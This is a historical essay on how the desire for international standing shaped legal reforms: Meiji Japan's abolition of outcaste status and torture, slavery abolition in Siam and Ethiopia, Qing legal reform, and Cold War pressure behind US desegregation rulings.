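The new government directly controlled lands with less than a quarter of the country's assessed rice harvest. Hereditary lords held most of the rest as domains with their own soldiers, taxes and courts. A country divided this way could not pay for a modern army, so in 1871 the government replaced the domains with prefectures run by its own officials.

The government also dismantled hereditary status. *Samurai disestablished* puts the samurai at five or six percent of a population of about thirty million. The government let commoners take family names in 1870, let samurai stop wearing swords in 1871 and opened farming and trade to them in 1872. In 1873 it introduced conscription, which ended the samurai's special claim to bear arms.

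The men who did this were samurai themselves, but they held office in the new state and lost much less than the rest of their class. Many other samurai resisted, and in 1877 the conscript army put down a samurai rebellion in Satsuma. Conscription did not bring commoners political rights, and the government spent the next decade suppressing a popular movement that demanded them.

### The end of outcaste status

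Hereditary outcastes ranked below the commoners. Most belonged to a group that officials called *eta*, which means "much filth". Many of them collected dead cattle and worked leather. The outcaste village of Furonodani, beside Kobe, had also provided guards for the severed heads of executed criminals, and in return it paid no rice tax. *The Return of the Outcast(e) Map* (2016), an essay by the historian Daniel Botsman, describes 1,093 people living there in 1871 on flood-prone land, next to a farming village with about 400 people and three or four times the space.

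On 12 October 1871 the Council of State, the central government, abolished the outcaste names in two short proclamations. The proclamations, both translated in *Social status laws in Japan* (Wetherall, 2009), put former outcastes on the ordinary population registers and gave them the same status and choice of occupation as commoners. Neither gives a reason or mentions foreigners or justice, but the second includes an instruction to the treasury to look into ending the exemption from land tax. The domains had disappeared only about six weeks earlier, and the government was trying to count and tax everyone in the country. Revenue is therefore the most likely motive, although the evidence is circumstantial.

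For much of the twentieth century, people credited the decree to a petition by Ōe Taku, a samurai official who said that the poverty of Furonodani had moved him. UCLA's *Japan and the Emancipator* reports a 2005 talk in which Botsman argued that Ōe really wanted to remove the stigma from leather work, because the new army needed boots and belts and the trade was short of labour. But Botsman's later essay acknowledges that this account of the decree's origin is no longer credible. The army's need for leather may explain why one official supported the reform, but it doesn't show why the government adopted it.

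Former outcastes lost their tax exemption when the decree made them commoners, but officials did not always give them equal treatment in return. In the province of Mimasaka, officials told them to go on disposing of dead animals. In western Japan, barbers and bathhouse owners put up notices that they would serve only people from the immediate neighbourhood, giving up some business from travellers in order to keep former outcastes out.

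The worst violence came in Mimasaka in May 1873. According to Howell's *Making Sense of Senseless Violence in Early Meiji Japan*, it began after the government used the phrase "blood tax" in its pronouncements on conscription and a man named Fudeyasu Utarō spread a rumour that a figure in white was going around draining the blood of men aged seventeen to forty. For six days, bands of peasants attacked government property and the villages of former outcastes. They mostly spared officials but killed 18 former outcastes, out of 24 dead in all, and burned 263 houses in those villages.

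Some villages escaped by handing the rioters written apologies for having behaved as equals. Tsugawahara refused, built dummy fortifications to make it look as if it had cannon, and lost all of its hundred or so houses. The confessions of the men condemned for the killings there are not wholly reliable, because the authorities extracted some of them by torture, but they agree that the motive was that the former outcastes had stopped showing deference. Howell points out that rioters under the shoguns had hardly ever attacked outcastes in this way, and that the killings stopped after the mid-1870s.

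The peasants hated conscription, which was a defensive reform, for many of the same reasons they hated the end of outcaste status. Both came from a distant government that seemed to be acting like foreigners, and the people within reach suffered for both. The government enforced its decree ending outcaste status by beheading fifteen men, fining nearly every commoner household in the province and having the apologies burned. The decree had much less effect on everyday contempt for the former outcastes. In the 1960s their communities were still segregated and poor, and in the mid-1970s a private detective was selling employers a list of their locations.

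### The *María Luz* and the brothels

In July 1872 a Peruvian ship, the *María Luz*, stopped at Yokohama for storm repairs with 230 Chinese men and boys and one girl on board, all under eight-year contracts to work in Peru. The ship arrived nine months after the decree emancipating Japan's outcastes, although some accounts treat the affair as a cause of that decree. The case exposed another form of bondage in Japan.

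Tinsman (2023) reconstructs the events in *Freeing Chinese Men on the María Luz*. A man named Mo-hing swam to a British warship and begged for protection. The British handed him to the Japanese authorities, who returned him to the María Luz. Its captain, Ricardo Herrera, ordered him whipped and cut off his braid. A British diplomat saw the injuries and urged Japan's foreign minister to investigate. Ōe Taku, by now acting governor of the prefecture, tried the case with British advisers. He found Herrera guilty of abuse but did not punish him, and brought the Chinese men and boys ashore.

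Herrera then sued to get them back. His British lawyer, Frederick Dickins, argued that Japan enforced the same kind of contract. Parents could sign a daughter over to a brothel for eight years or more, and a Japanese court had upheld a fifteen-year contract on a girl sold at twelve. Ōe replied on 27 September that these contracts were a "peculiar domestic institution", the old American euphemism for slavery, and had no bearing on whether Japan must send people abroad against their will. He refused to enforce the Chinese contracts, and Russia upheld his rulings when Peru took the dispute to arbitration.

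Ōe had won the case by conceding the comparison with Japan's brothel contracts. According to Mihalopoulos's *Freedom, Slavery and the Meiji Restoration*, officials in the justice and foreign ministries feared that the "civilized world" would condemn Japan if it went on enforcing those contracts. On 2 November, five weeks after the ruling, the Council of State banned the buying and selling of people, released prostitutes and entertainers from their terms of service, and barred the courts from hearing claims for their debts. A week later the justice ministry explained that the contracts had reduced these women to the level of oxen and horses, which could not be asked to repay a loan.

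The writer Kuroiwa Hisako, whom Wetherall summarizes, thinks the government would never have done this without outside pressure. The five-week interval and the officials' worries support her view. Some Japanese officials also objected to the trade on moral grounds. Ōe called the sale of girls to brothels "repugnant to natural justice", and in 1870 the government had already forbidden parents to sell children to Chinese merchants, though that ban concerned children who were leaving the country.

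The women gained little. By early 1873 the finance ministry had brought in a "room rental" system, in which a prostitute became a licensed contractor who rented a room from the brothel and usually borrowed money from its owner. She was free to leave, but if she could not repay the loan, the owner could sue to make her work. Critics had objected that the old contracts lacked the woman's consent, so the new ones recorded it. Wetherall says that women who ran away were likely to be hunted down, and that Japan did not clearly outlaw debt servitude until after the Second World War.

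The court left the Chinese girl, an eight-year-old whom Herrera called María, with him on the ship. Tinsman suggests this was because her case resembled those of the Japanese women, and pressing it would have undermined the distinction on which Ōe based his ruling. A Chinese official asked for her release, and Ōe sent someone to fetch her on 5 October, but Herrera had sailed with her the day before.

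### Torture and the penal code

Western governments watched Japan's criminal law closely, because it would apply to their citizens if the consular courts closed. *Making it Their Own* (Croydon, 2018) explains that Japan had no common criminal law under the shoguns. Each lord punished crime as he saw fit, and only the top magistrates could read the shogunate's manual. The new rulers first issued codes based on old Chinese models, partly because they resented rewriting their law to please foreigners, but Western governments ignored these codes. The ministry of justice then turned to the French code, which several other countries had already adopted, and to Gustave Boissonade, a French jurist who was teaching in Japan.

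In 1875 Boissonade happened to see an interrogator torturing a suspect. He petitioned the justice minister to stop the practice at once, and argued in a separate report that Japan had no hope of escaping the unequal treaties while it tortured people. He seems to have acted out of revulsion and then chosen the argument most likely to work. The minister took up the matter immediately. The Chamber of Elders, which reviewed legislation, would not ban torture outright, but it changed the requirement for a conviction from a confession to proof. English-language newspapers continued to criticize the use of torture, and in 1878 the American lawyer David Dudley Field cited it as a reason to keep the treaties. In 1879 the government rescinded every regulation that allowed torture.

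The new penal code, in force from 1 January 1882, made all Japanese equal before the law and barred punishment for any act that was not already a crime by law. It ended public executions and was in some ways milder than the French code it was based on. It also abolished the legal status of mistresses. Most members of the Chamber of Elders wanted to keep that status, but they gave it up because they could not defend it to Westerners.

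In provisions that foreigners were unlikely to examine, the drafters wrote the law to suit themselves. Boissonade's text punished people who used serious violence to obstruct an official in a lawful duty. The translation omitted "lawful" and "serious", so the police could arrest people for passive resistance. After he left the project, officials changed the penalty for leading an insurrection from life imprisonment to death. Defence lawyers appeared in court for the first time but could question witnesses only through the judge. Judges still prized confessions, and prosecutors sometimes broke the law to get them during the secret preliminary investigation.

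### Revision of the treaties

Many officials thought the new code too lenient and wanted to get rid of it. In July 1883 the Chamber of Elders declared that it would abolish the codes of 1882 and revive the Chinese-style code of 1871. The government kept the 1882 codes because it needed them in its negotiations with the Western powers, and it controlled its opponents by decree instead. It censored the press, restricted political meetings and, from 1887, could keep troublesome people away from the Imperial Palace. Without the treaties, the government might have abolished the more humane code within two years.

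It is harder to show that the code won Japan equality. By 1886 the powers had provisionally agreed to give up extraterritoriality within five years, but they wanted to approve Japan's laws in advance and set up special tribunals for cases involving foreigners. When the terms became public, public anger forced the foreign minister, Inoue Kaoru, to resign. His successor, Ōkuma Shigenobu, survived an assassination attempt in 1889. Japan then dealt with the powers one at a time. Britain signed in July 1894, more than twelve years after the code took effect, and its consular courts closed five years later. Croydon attributes the British decision to the prospect of an ally in the Far East and adds that Japan's victory over China in 1895 helped. But Britain signed before that war began, so the victory can only have influenced the other powers. Legal reform removed the best excuse for refusing Japan,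 but Britain agreed when it had a strategic reason to.

Once a date was set for the end of extraterritoriality, the ministry of justice resumed work on the penal code. The government kept torture illegal, but the 1907 code defined crimes more broadly and gave judges much more freedom in sentencing, at a time when the ministry tightly controlled judges. Lawyers and members of parliament had delayed the code for years because they feared it would endanger human rights.

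### The same treaty for Korea

Japan began imposing such treaties on others long before it escaped its own. In 1876, after a clash between a Japanese warship and Korean coastal forts, it forced Korea to open ports to Japanese trade. The treaty declared Korea a sovereign state with the same rights as Japan, but it let Japanese consuls try Japanese subjects there and gave Koreans in Japan no matching privilege. Western diplomats justified the same privilege in Japan on the grounds that its courts were backward. Japan could hardly use that argument in 1876, since its own interrogators could still lawfully torture suspects.

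Botsman holds, in Croydon's summary, that Japanese leaders gradually came to want a modern penal system so that they could play the politics of civilization in Asia themselves. According to Princeton University Press, his book on the history of punishment in Japan ends with how these ideas shaped punishment in Japan's colonies. The rivalry that gave Japan a reason to stop torturing its own people also gave it a reason to dominate Korea, which its leaders did not want a rival power to control. Japan fought China over Korea in 1894–95 and Russia in 1904–05. It made Korea a protectorate in 1905, six years after the foreign consuls had closed their courts in Japan, and annexed it in 1910.

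## Treaty records: legal reform as the price of equal status

Japan ended judicial torture and adopted a French-style penal code partly because it wanted to be rid of the foreign consular courts. Western powers held similar privileges in other states of Asia and Africa, and the treaties show what those powers demanded and offered in return. Treaties are weaker evidence of why a ruler freed slaves or gave up a cruel punishment, because they seldom record the ruler's other reasons.

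### The standard of civilization

*The Return of the Standard of Civilization* (Fidler 2001) takes six requirements from Gerrit Gong's 1984 history of the standard, the best-known on the subject. A state had to guarantee foreigners' basic rights as the West understood them, have a bureaucracy that could govern and organize the country's defence, and have Western-style courts and written codes that administered justice fairly. It also had to maintain diplomatic relations, obey international law and conform to Western customs and norms. The last requirement covered slavery, because Europeans regarded its suppression as a mark of civilization.

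The other five requirements had little to do with how a state treated its own people. Fidler notes that a government did not have to treat its own nationals as well as it treated Westerners. He follows the lawyer Georg Schwarzenberger, who argued in 1955 that the test had lost much of its ethical content as Western power expanded. In practice, the powers asked whether a government was stable enough to make binding commitments, and whether it could and would protect foreigners' lives, liberty and property. A state could meet both conditions and still have slaves. The slaves might gain indirectly, if courts built to reassure foreigners also protected local people, or if a government abolished slavery so that foreigners could not use it as an excuse.

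### Why a ruler might accept the bargain

Foreign courts in a ruler's own capital were a visible loss of sovereignty, and the hope of closing them gave the ruler an argument for reform at home. If nobles objected to losing their slaves, or judges to a new code, the ruler could reply that the country would not regain its jurisdiction without these reforms. Some subjects wanted reform for their own reasons. Fidler cites a 1925 book on Shanghai which reports that Chinese businessmen successfully lobbied for legal reform so they could compete with Western traders.

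The incentive depended on how much the ruler trusted the promise. Suppose a ruler valued full jurisdiction at 10 and the support lost through reform at 4. Reform would be worthwhile if the powers were more than 40% likely to keep their word. But the powers decided when a state had reformed enough, and their merchants benefited from the consular courts, so they had a reason to keep finding faults. A ruler who expected this would do best to choose reforms that lost little support and that foreigners were likely to notice.

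### Siam

In 1855 Siam, now Thailand, gave British subjects free trade and consular jurisdiction in the Bowring Treaty, and by 1870 it had signed similar treaties with many other Western countries. *From Extraterritoriality to Equality*, a 1956 thesis by the Thai diplomat Suthiwartnarueput, explains that the treaties had no time limit and that Siam could not cancel them alone. King Chulalongkorn, who came to the throne in 1868, understood that the Western powers based their privileges on the defects of Siamese law. He hired foreign advisers, reformed the courts and began to codify the laws.

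Many Siamese slaves were debtors or the children of debtors. Cruikshank (1975) notes that observers had long thought their condition closer to debt bondage than to slavery in the Americas. Suan Sunandha Rajabhat University estimates that slaves made up more than a third of the population. Slaves could buy their freedom, but those who never raised the money remained slaves for life, and their children were born into slavery.

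The king ended the system gradually. Under a law of August 1874, the price of freedom for slaves' children born since 1868 began to fall when they turned eight, and they became free at 21. The oldest turned 21 in 1889, so no owner had to give up an adult worker until then. A law of 1905 freed everyone else who had been born a slave and reduced the price of freedom for the remaining slaves. The table lists these steps alongside the history of the foreign courts.

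| Year | Slavery in Siam | Foreign jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| 1855–70 | – | Britain and then other powers acquire it |
| 1874 | Law on slaves' children | No date set for ending it |
| 1902 | – | Siam seeks to end it, starting a long dispute with Britain |
| 1905 | General abolition law | Talks with Britain reach deadlock |
| 1909 | – | New treaty with Britain; Siam gives up four Malay states |
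| 1920–27 | – | New treaties end nearly all of it |
| 1939 | – | The last privileges end |

The 1874 law came 28 years before the dispute with Britain began. Thai Enquirer's *The legacy of slavery and emancipation in Thailand* quotes the king's argument that slaves' children "are born innocent", and suggests that the government also wanted more free labour for a commercial economy. It gives foreign pressure the decisive role only in 1905. *The Decline of Property Rights in Man in Thailand, 1800–1913* (2009) finds both domestic and international political motives, and that economic change made abolition much easier. Over the century, a head tax and military conscription replaced slavery and compulsory labour for the state. Abolition therefore also helped the state raise soldiers and revenue, and a treaty historian could easily overstate foreign influence.

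Foreign pressure did not protect the king from his opponents, at least at first. According to Country Studies' *Chulalongkorn's Reforms*, his early decrees provoked a conservative revolt in December 1874, and he waited more than a decade before trying anything as ambitious again. He also had to overcome an older idea of law, which Engel (1975) explains in *Law and Kingship in Thailand during the Reign of King Chulalongkorn*. Siamese kings could interpret the traditional code, which had a chapter on slavery, but in theory they could not replace it. A royal command that departed from the code was supposed to lapse eventually. Engel says pressure from the colonial powers and the spread of Western ideas among the elite weakened this theory. The foreigners' demand for modern codes probably made it easier for Chulalongkorn to legislate on matters that earlier kings had left alone.

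Siam gained equal status late, and it took more than legal reform. *The Anglo-Siamese Negotiations, 1900-1909* traces how talks that were simple at the start grew more complex and stalled, until Siam gave up territory in a treaty that settled them. Suthiwartnarueput thinks that Siam's entry into the First World War on the Allied side and its membership of the League of Nations may also have helped bring about the treaties of the 1920s. Englehart (2010), in *Representing civilization*, argues that Siam gained its place among sovereign states without much military power because its elite behaved as Europeans thought civilized people should, and used European ideas of class to overcome racial prejudice.

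The treaties could also discourage reform. *Western Imperialism and Defensive Underdevelopment of Property Rights Institutions in Siam* (2016) compares Siam with Japan, whose treaties had different terms. It finds that foreign threats gave Japan a reason to modernize but pushed Siam to deliberately keep its property rights weak.

Still, Siam did not bring slavery back when the consular courts closed. The reform was uneven, and Cruikshank notes that the law of 1905 took effect only later in the Lao states, on the edge of the king's territory.

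### Qing China

Foreign armies occupied Beijing in 1900 after the Boxer Uprising, and in the settlement of 1901 the Qing government agreed to renegotiate its commercial treaties. Britain and China signed a new treaty at Shanghai on 5 September 1902, published in the UK Treaty Series as the *Treaty between the United Kingdom and China respecting Commercial Relations* (1903). Article XII notes China's "strong desire" to bring its judicial system into line with Western ones. Britain explicitly promised to help, and to give up extraterritoriality once it was satisfied that the state of Chinese law, its administration and "other considerations" justified doing so.

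Article XII is far less exact than the rest of the treaty. Other articles gave China one year to revise its mining rules and two years to clear artificial obstructions from the Canton River, and the article on internal trade taxes has sixteen sections and a starting date. Article XII has no deadline, names no law that China had to change, provides for no arbiter and does not mention torture or slavery. The words "other considerations" also allowed Britain to keep its courts even if it accepted that Chinese law was good enough.

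The Qing government did begin to change its laws. It abolished death by slicing in 1905 and restricted slavery in 1910. The dates are consistent with reform in pursuit of equal status, but the dynasty, which fell in 1912, had also just lost a war and was reforming its army, schools and administration at the same time.

By the early 1920s a Chinese lawyer, M. T. Z. Tyau, was arguing in a British law journal that China's progress in legal reform was one reason to end extraterritoriality. Britain and the United States gave up their rights only in January 1943, just over forty years after the promise, when China was their ally against Japan. The Chinese code was not the reason for their decision, and they lost little by it, since Japan then held Shanghai and most of the other large treaty ports.

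The promise may still have had an effect in 1905, since Qing officials could act on it without knowing how long the powers would delay. But later Chinese governments had good reason to trust it less. A government deciding how much to spend on courts or on its army could conclude from the 1943 treaties that strategic usefulness mattered more than good law, as Japan could have from its 1894 treaty with Britain.

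### Ethiopia

Ethiopia, which Europeans called Abyssinia, defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 and won recognition as an independent state. European powers nevertheless claimed jurisdiction over their own nationals there and complained about slavery. *The League of Nations, Ethiopia, and the Making of States* describes slave-raiding as central to the empire's expansion. Menilek II had forbidden the buying and selling of slaves in 1875, before he became emperor, and in 1890 he joined an international agreement to suppress the trade in stages. But raiders kept devastating whole regions, because provincial governors could not pay their soldiers and let them loot.

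After the First World War, British anti-slavery campaigners wanted the new League of Nations to send commissioners to Ethiopia. The regent Ras Tafari, who became Emperor Haile Selassie in 1930, had considered joining in 1919 to protect the country from its neighbours. He applied in August 1923, apparently because he feared the campaigners would win something like a League mandate, which would have put Ethiopia under foreign supervision. He had to persuade the empress, leading clergy and provincial lords, and one of his arguments was that membership would make it easier to buy weapons.

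Some people in Britain saw League membership as a way to end slavery in Ethiopia. In July 1923, according to Hansard, a member of parliament asked the prime minister to propose Ethiopia for membership so that the League could use its full influence against slavery. The Foreign Office wanted to keep Ethiopia out because it doubted that the central government controlled its provinces and thought slavery made the application absurd, but its instructions reached the British delegate too late. France supported the application, partly because its port of Djibouti depended on Ethiopian trade. The League's Assembly admitted Ethiopia unanimously in September.

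In return, Ethiopia signed a declaration containing three promises, which the foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, later listed in Hansard. Ethiopia would "endeavour to secure the complete suppression of slavery", follow the existing rules on importing arms into Africa, and give the League's Council information and consider its recommendations. The declaration set no date for ending slavery. According to *The League of Nations, Ethiopia, and the Making of States*, several delegates accepted that Ethiopia might not yet be able to keep its promises, but voted to admit it because membership would help its government keep them.

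The League then did very little. In April 1927 a British minister told parliament that, as far as he knew, the League had never written to Ethiopia about its assurances (Hansard). France protected Ethiopia from criticism, Italy took little interest in slavery until the 1930s, and Britain sometimes used the threat of criticism to get other things it wanted. In this case, rivalry among the outside powers weakened the pressure to reform, and Ras Tafari took advantage of that rivalry. The League also had no practical plan for ending slavery in a country whose central government had so little power over the provinces.

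The threat of intervention did more to advance reform than the declaration. In the early 1930s, after a League inquiry into forced labour in Liberia, Haile Selassie asked the British anti-slavery society to send him advisers. When Lord Noel-Buxton visited in 1932, the emperor agreed to appoint special judges and police to deal with slavery. Noel-Buxton then sent his report to the League without showing it to the emperor, and wrote in *The Times* about a possible League mandate. One of the emperor's foreign advisers complained that this was holding back reform.

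In 1935, shortly before invading Ethiopia, Italy gave the League Council a long memorandum that called the country a slave state which had broken its treaties and did not deserve to be treated as a state. The other Council members replied that only the Council could make recommendations about Ethiopia's undertakings of 1923, and that it had never made any. They added that Ethiopia seemed no more disorderly than when the League admitted it. The reply did not save Ethiopia, because Britain and France wanted to placate Italy and weakened the sanctions against it. By 1938 both had recognized Italian rule. Ethiopia's promise to reform had given Italy a pretext, though Italy had wanted the country since the 1890s and would probably have found another.

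### Who applied the test

Critics see the standard of civilization mainly as a tool of empire. Linklater (2016), in *The ‘Standard of Civilisation’ in World Politics*, argues that international lawyers invented it to defend Europeans' right to colonize and control other societies. Drawing on Gong and the political scientist Shogo Suzuki, he says the imperial powers claimed an unconditional right to judge other ways of life and decide their future. Fidler cites a similar argument by the legal scholar Antony Anghie, that lawyers first asserted a gap between civilized and uncivilized nations and then devised techniques for closing it.

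The requirements were also loose enough for the judges to reach whatever verdict suited them. Linklater, drawing on Turan Kayaoğlu, describes a dinner that the British foreign secretary gave for a Japanese mission in 1872. A Swedish diplomat remarked on the guests' high level of culture for "Easterners", and their European clothes helped persuade the Europeans that they were at least "semi-civilised". Lai, in *Sovereignty and “Civilization”*, calls the idea "ideological window dressing for power politics" and describes how Japan turned it against China during and after their war of 1894–95. A state could therefore win favour by adopting European dress and, once accepted, use the same language to justify its own conquests.

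The powers did not have to pass the test themselves. In 1923 British officials knew that slavery persisted in League mandates and in other states that might join. In the 1930s the Ethiopian minister in London wrote to the League about the torture of an Italian political prisoner, and its staff found excuses not to circulate the letter. Council members did not publicize Italy's use of poison gas in Ethiopia. The historian Rose Parfitt argues that even admission to the League kept Ethiopia inferior, because Ethiopia had to accept special obligations despite passing the ordinary tests.

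These criticisms are largely right about the motives of those who applied the standard, but slaves in Siam could benefit from reform even if the British consul was insincere. Defenders can reasonably claim that foreign demands made it more urgent for Siam to finish the abolition it had begun in 1874, and that fear of foreign supervision moved Haile Selassie to act against slavery. They can also point out that League membership gave Ethiopia a platform. Haile Selassie's appeal to the Assembly in 1936 won wide public support in Britain and the United States, which may have helped Ethiopia recover its independence after the war. The standard is harder to defend as a bargain, because none of the three states got equal status simply by reforming its laws.

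Fidler considers the realist view that the standard reflects only the lack of a balance of power. He thinks this view neglects the real difficulty of dealings between very different societies, but he agrees that the strongest states decide what the standard contains. A single dominant power could therefore impose conditions on weaker states more consistently than Britain, France and Italy did on Ethiopia, because no rival power could protect them. Whether that helped people in bondage would depend on what the dominant power demanded, and the nineteenth-century powers asked first for the protection of their own citizens.

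## Government archives: the Cold War and American civil rights

After 1945 no foreign power could make the United States reform its laws in return for equal status, as Britain had done with Siam. But the United States wanted the support of governments and peoples in Asia, Africa and Latin America against the Soviet Union, and it could not get that by force. Meanwhile, southern states segregated schools, trains and restaurants by race under laws known as Jim Crow, and kept most Black citizens from voting. Mobs that murdered Black people usually escaped punishment.

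American diplomats reported to Washington on what foreigners made of this, in dispatches meant for their superiors and not for voters or a court.

### What the embassies reported

*Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (Dudziak 1988) draws on State Department files from the 1940s and early 1950s. In December 1946 the consul in Fiji sent home a local article on the persecution of Black Americans that described the lynching of four people in Georgia that summer. He thought the article was biased and planned to raise this tactfully with the editor. In May 1948 a Shanghai newspaper wrote that the atomic bomb and the dollar were enough to dominate the world, but leading it required "a kind of moral superiority". A columnist in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, called segregation in Washington the greatest propaganda gift any country could give the Kremlin.

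Diplomats often discounted criticism from the left but found it harder to dismiss critics who liked the United States. In 1948 the embassy in Athens reported that a writer for a conservative Greek newspaper, usually friendly to Americans, had come back from the South appalled, and that most educated Athenians agreed with her. In 1950 a Dutch official told an American diplomat that Communists grossly exaggerated American racism, but that the truth was bad enough to give their lies a solid foundation.

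The Soviet press often wrote about American racism. In August 1946 the US embassy in Moscow sent Washington a translated article from the newspaper *Trud* about lynching and the near-slavery of Black farm workers. The article drew on American newspapers. By 1949 the embassy listed the "Negro question" among the main themes of Soviet propaganda about the United States. One embassy official thought, probably correctly, that the Soviet government had no wish to help Black Americans, but the articles could still embarrass Washington.

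Segregation also humiliated foreign officials. In November 1947 Haiti's agriculture minister, François Georges, arrived for a conference at a hotel in Biloxi, Mississippi. The hotel had confirmed his room without knowing he was Black. The staff told him to sleep and eat in separate quarters, and he left. Haiti's ambassador warned that his government might refuse all invitations to states where its delegates could expect such treatment.

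Foreign protest did little for individual victims. State governors did not need foreign goodwill, and their voters might punish them for seeking it. Mississippi sentenced two fourteen-year-old Black boys to death for murdering their white employer, and by mid-January 1947 the US embassy in London had received 302 protests, 48 of them petitions with several hundred signatures each. The governor refused clemency. Virginia's governor also refused clemency to seven Black men condemned for raping a white woman. According to the historian Eric Rise, he did so partly because he did not want to appear to give in to radicals.

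### From publicity to the courts

The State Department first tried better publicity, which was easier than reform. In 1947 an American official in Burma wrote a newspaper article saying that more than fifty Black Americans held major university posts, but he did not mention segregation. In 1952 the department sponsored a tour of Africa by Max Yergan, a Black activist who had broken with the Communists. In Nigeria he told audiences that race relations were moving towards full civil rights. A Lagos newspaper replied that two world wars had brought no dramatic change for Africans or Black Americans.

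Black Americans appealed to the foreign audience themselves. In October 1947 the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the largest civil rights organization, petitioned the United Nations. The Soviet Union proposed an investigation, which the UN's human rights commission rejected. But the US attorney general, Tom Clark, said the petition had humiliated him, and he announced that he would strengthen his department's civil rights section.

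Congress would not pass President Harry Truman's civil rights bills, so his Justice Department turned to the Supreme Court. In 1948 the department intervened in a case about agreements between landowners not to sell houses to Black buyers. It quoted a 1946 letter in which Dean Acheson, then acting secretary of state, had complained that discrimination damaged foreign relations. In 1949, in a case about segregated railway dining cars, it quoted Soviet magazines. The Court sided with the department both times without discussing foreign policy.

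In December 1952 the Justice Department filed a brief in *Brown v. Board of Education*, a group of lawsuits against segregated schools. The brief, reproduced online as the *US Gov’t Amicus Curiae Brief for Brown v. Bd. of Education*, warns that discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills". Most of its evidence for this comes from a new letter by Acheson, by then secretary of state. He wrote that the damage to foreign relations had grown steadily over six years, that normally friendly peoples increasingly thought the United States hypocritical, and that foreign critics had singled out school segregation. He called discrimination "a source of constant embarrassment to this Government".

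Acheson wrote that letter because the attorney general had asked for it. Philip Elman, a government lawyer who worked on the briefs, said that the first pressure to intervene in the 1948 case came from two Interior Department officials, and that the State Department then supplied a letter. So officials who already opposed segregation may have chosen the argument they thought would persuade the Court, much as Boissonade argued from the unequal treaties when he wanted Japan to stop torturing suspects. Dudziak replies that the mass of dispatches shows the Truman administration considered the foreign damage a grave problem in itself. The dispatches show that the worry was real, but it is harder to tell from them how much it mattered compared with other motives. Truman also wanted Black votes in the 1948 election, and the Black labour leader A. Philip Randolph had called for civil disobedience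 against segregation in the army. Dudziak claims only that foreign policy was one critical factor among several.

On 17 May 1954 the Court ruled unanimously that segregated public schools violated the Constitution. Its opinion does not mention foreign affairs, and Dudziak (1988) made no claim about why the justices voted as they did. *Brown as a Cold War Case* (Dudziak 2004) added evidence that they knew racial discrimination was hurting the country's image abroad. When Justice William Douglas visited India in 1950, the first question anyone asked him was why America tolerated lynching. Chief Justice Earl Warren said in August 1954 that the way the American system solved its problems would do more for its security than its stock of hydrogen bombs. But Warren said this three months after the decision, and the justices' awareness of the problem does not show that it influenced their votes.

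The government quickly publicized the ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education* abroad. Within an hour the Voice of America, its foreign broadcasting service, was sending the news to Eastern Europe. Every daily newspaper in India put it on the front page, and the consul in Dakar reported enthusiasm across French West Africa, with some doubt about whether the states would obey. The Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* called the ruling propaganda and pointed out that the Court had put off any decision on enforcement. President Dwight Eisenhower, who had taken office in January 1953, repeatedly declined to endorse the ruling in public, although he faced the same rival and foreign critics as Truman had.

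### Interest convergence

In *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma*, the legal scholar Derrick Bell (1980) asked why the Supreme Court turned against segregated schools in 1954, when Black plaintiffs had been challenging them for a hundred years. Until then, courts that found Black schools inferior had only ordered states to make them equal. Bell argued that Black Americans win racial equality only when it also serves the interests of white Americans, and that even then courts will not grant a remedy that threatens the superior status of middle- and upper-class whites.

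Bell identified three white interests behind the decision. One was American credibility with "emerging third world peoples", which lawyers for both the NAACP and the government had raised before the Court. Another was the loyalty of Black Americans, especially veterans whom white southerners had attacked on their return from the Second World War. In 1949 the singer and actor Paul Robeson had said it was unthinkable that Black Americans would fight the Soviet Union for their oppressors. Third, Bell thought some whites saw segregation as an obstacle to industry in the South. He accepted that other whites opposed segregation on moral grounds, but thought that, as with the abolition of slavery, there were too few of them to bring about the change alone.

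Bell offered little direct evidence that these interests moved the Court, and admitted that his points might seem insufficient. Dudziak's archival work supplied much of the missing evidence on foreign policy, and she presented it as support for his thesis. It better supports the claim that the government's interests had changed than the claim that reform comes *only* when interests converge. The word "only" makes the thesis hard to refute, because anyone can find some white interest behind a reform afterward. The legal scholar Aziz Huq asks what Bell counted as an "interest", since he apparently did not count everything. A proper test would require listing white interests in advance and then seeing whether reform followed them.

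White Americans also had conflicting interests, much as a ruler facing conquest has more reason to reform than landowners who would keep their estates under the conqueror. The State Department gained from the decision, while white parents in South Carolina could see only a loss. Bell notes that poorer whites felt betrayed by it, since they expected white elites to keep them above Black people.

### Little Rock and what foreigners could see

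In 1955 the Supreme Court told school districts to desegregate "with all deliberate speed" but set no deadline. When Arkansas resisted the admission of nine Black students to Central High School in Little Rock in 1957, newspapers around the world followed the crisis. Eisenhower sent federal troops to get the students into the school, and the foreign press praised him.

Arkansas then adopted a "pupil placement law", which set up complicated procedures for deciding whether a child could change schools. Such laws let officials keep most schools segregated without mentioning race. The Supreme Court upheld placement laws in southern states, and Dudziak found that newspapers that had covered Little Rock in detail did not report those decisions. Administrative procedures were much harder for foreign correspondents to photograph than soldiers outside a school.

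Dudziak concludes that the principle announced in 1954 was enough to protect the country's reputation, and that it helped the American image "whether or not actual desegregation followed". On this reading, the Court's delay in 1955 did not hurt the State Department, and the government had to act only when open defiance threatened the principle's value as a symbol. By 1964 only about one in a hundred Black pupils in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. Meiji Japan's ban on selling girls to brothels is a close parallel, since it removed what had embarrassed the government in court but left the women in debt to the brothel owners.

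Dudziak's argument explains both why the federal government acted and why it stopped so early. It also implies that competition for reputation does little to correct wrongs that officials can hide.

### African diplomats and the Civil Rights Act

More than a dozen African countries became independent in 1960, and both superpowers wanted their support. The new countries' diplomats often drove between the United Nations in New York and their embassies in Washington, and restaurants along Route 40 in Maryland refused to serve some of them. The State Department apologized, asked the owners to serve diplomats, and backed a state law against segregated restaurants.

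The federal government could have settled for the easier remedy of special treatment for foreigners. Truman's civil rights committee had found that businesses in Washington turned away foreign officials whom they mistook for Black Americans, then admitted them once they proved they were not Americans. Even if all the restaurants on Route 40 had done the same, they would still have refused to serve Black Americans.

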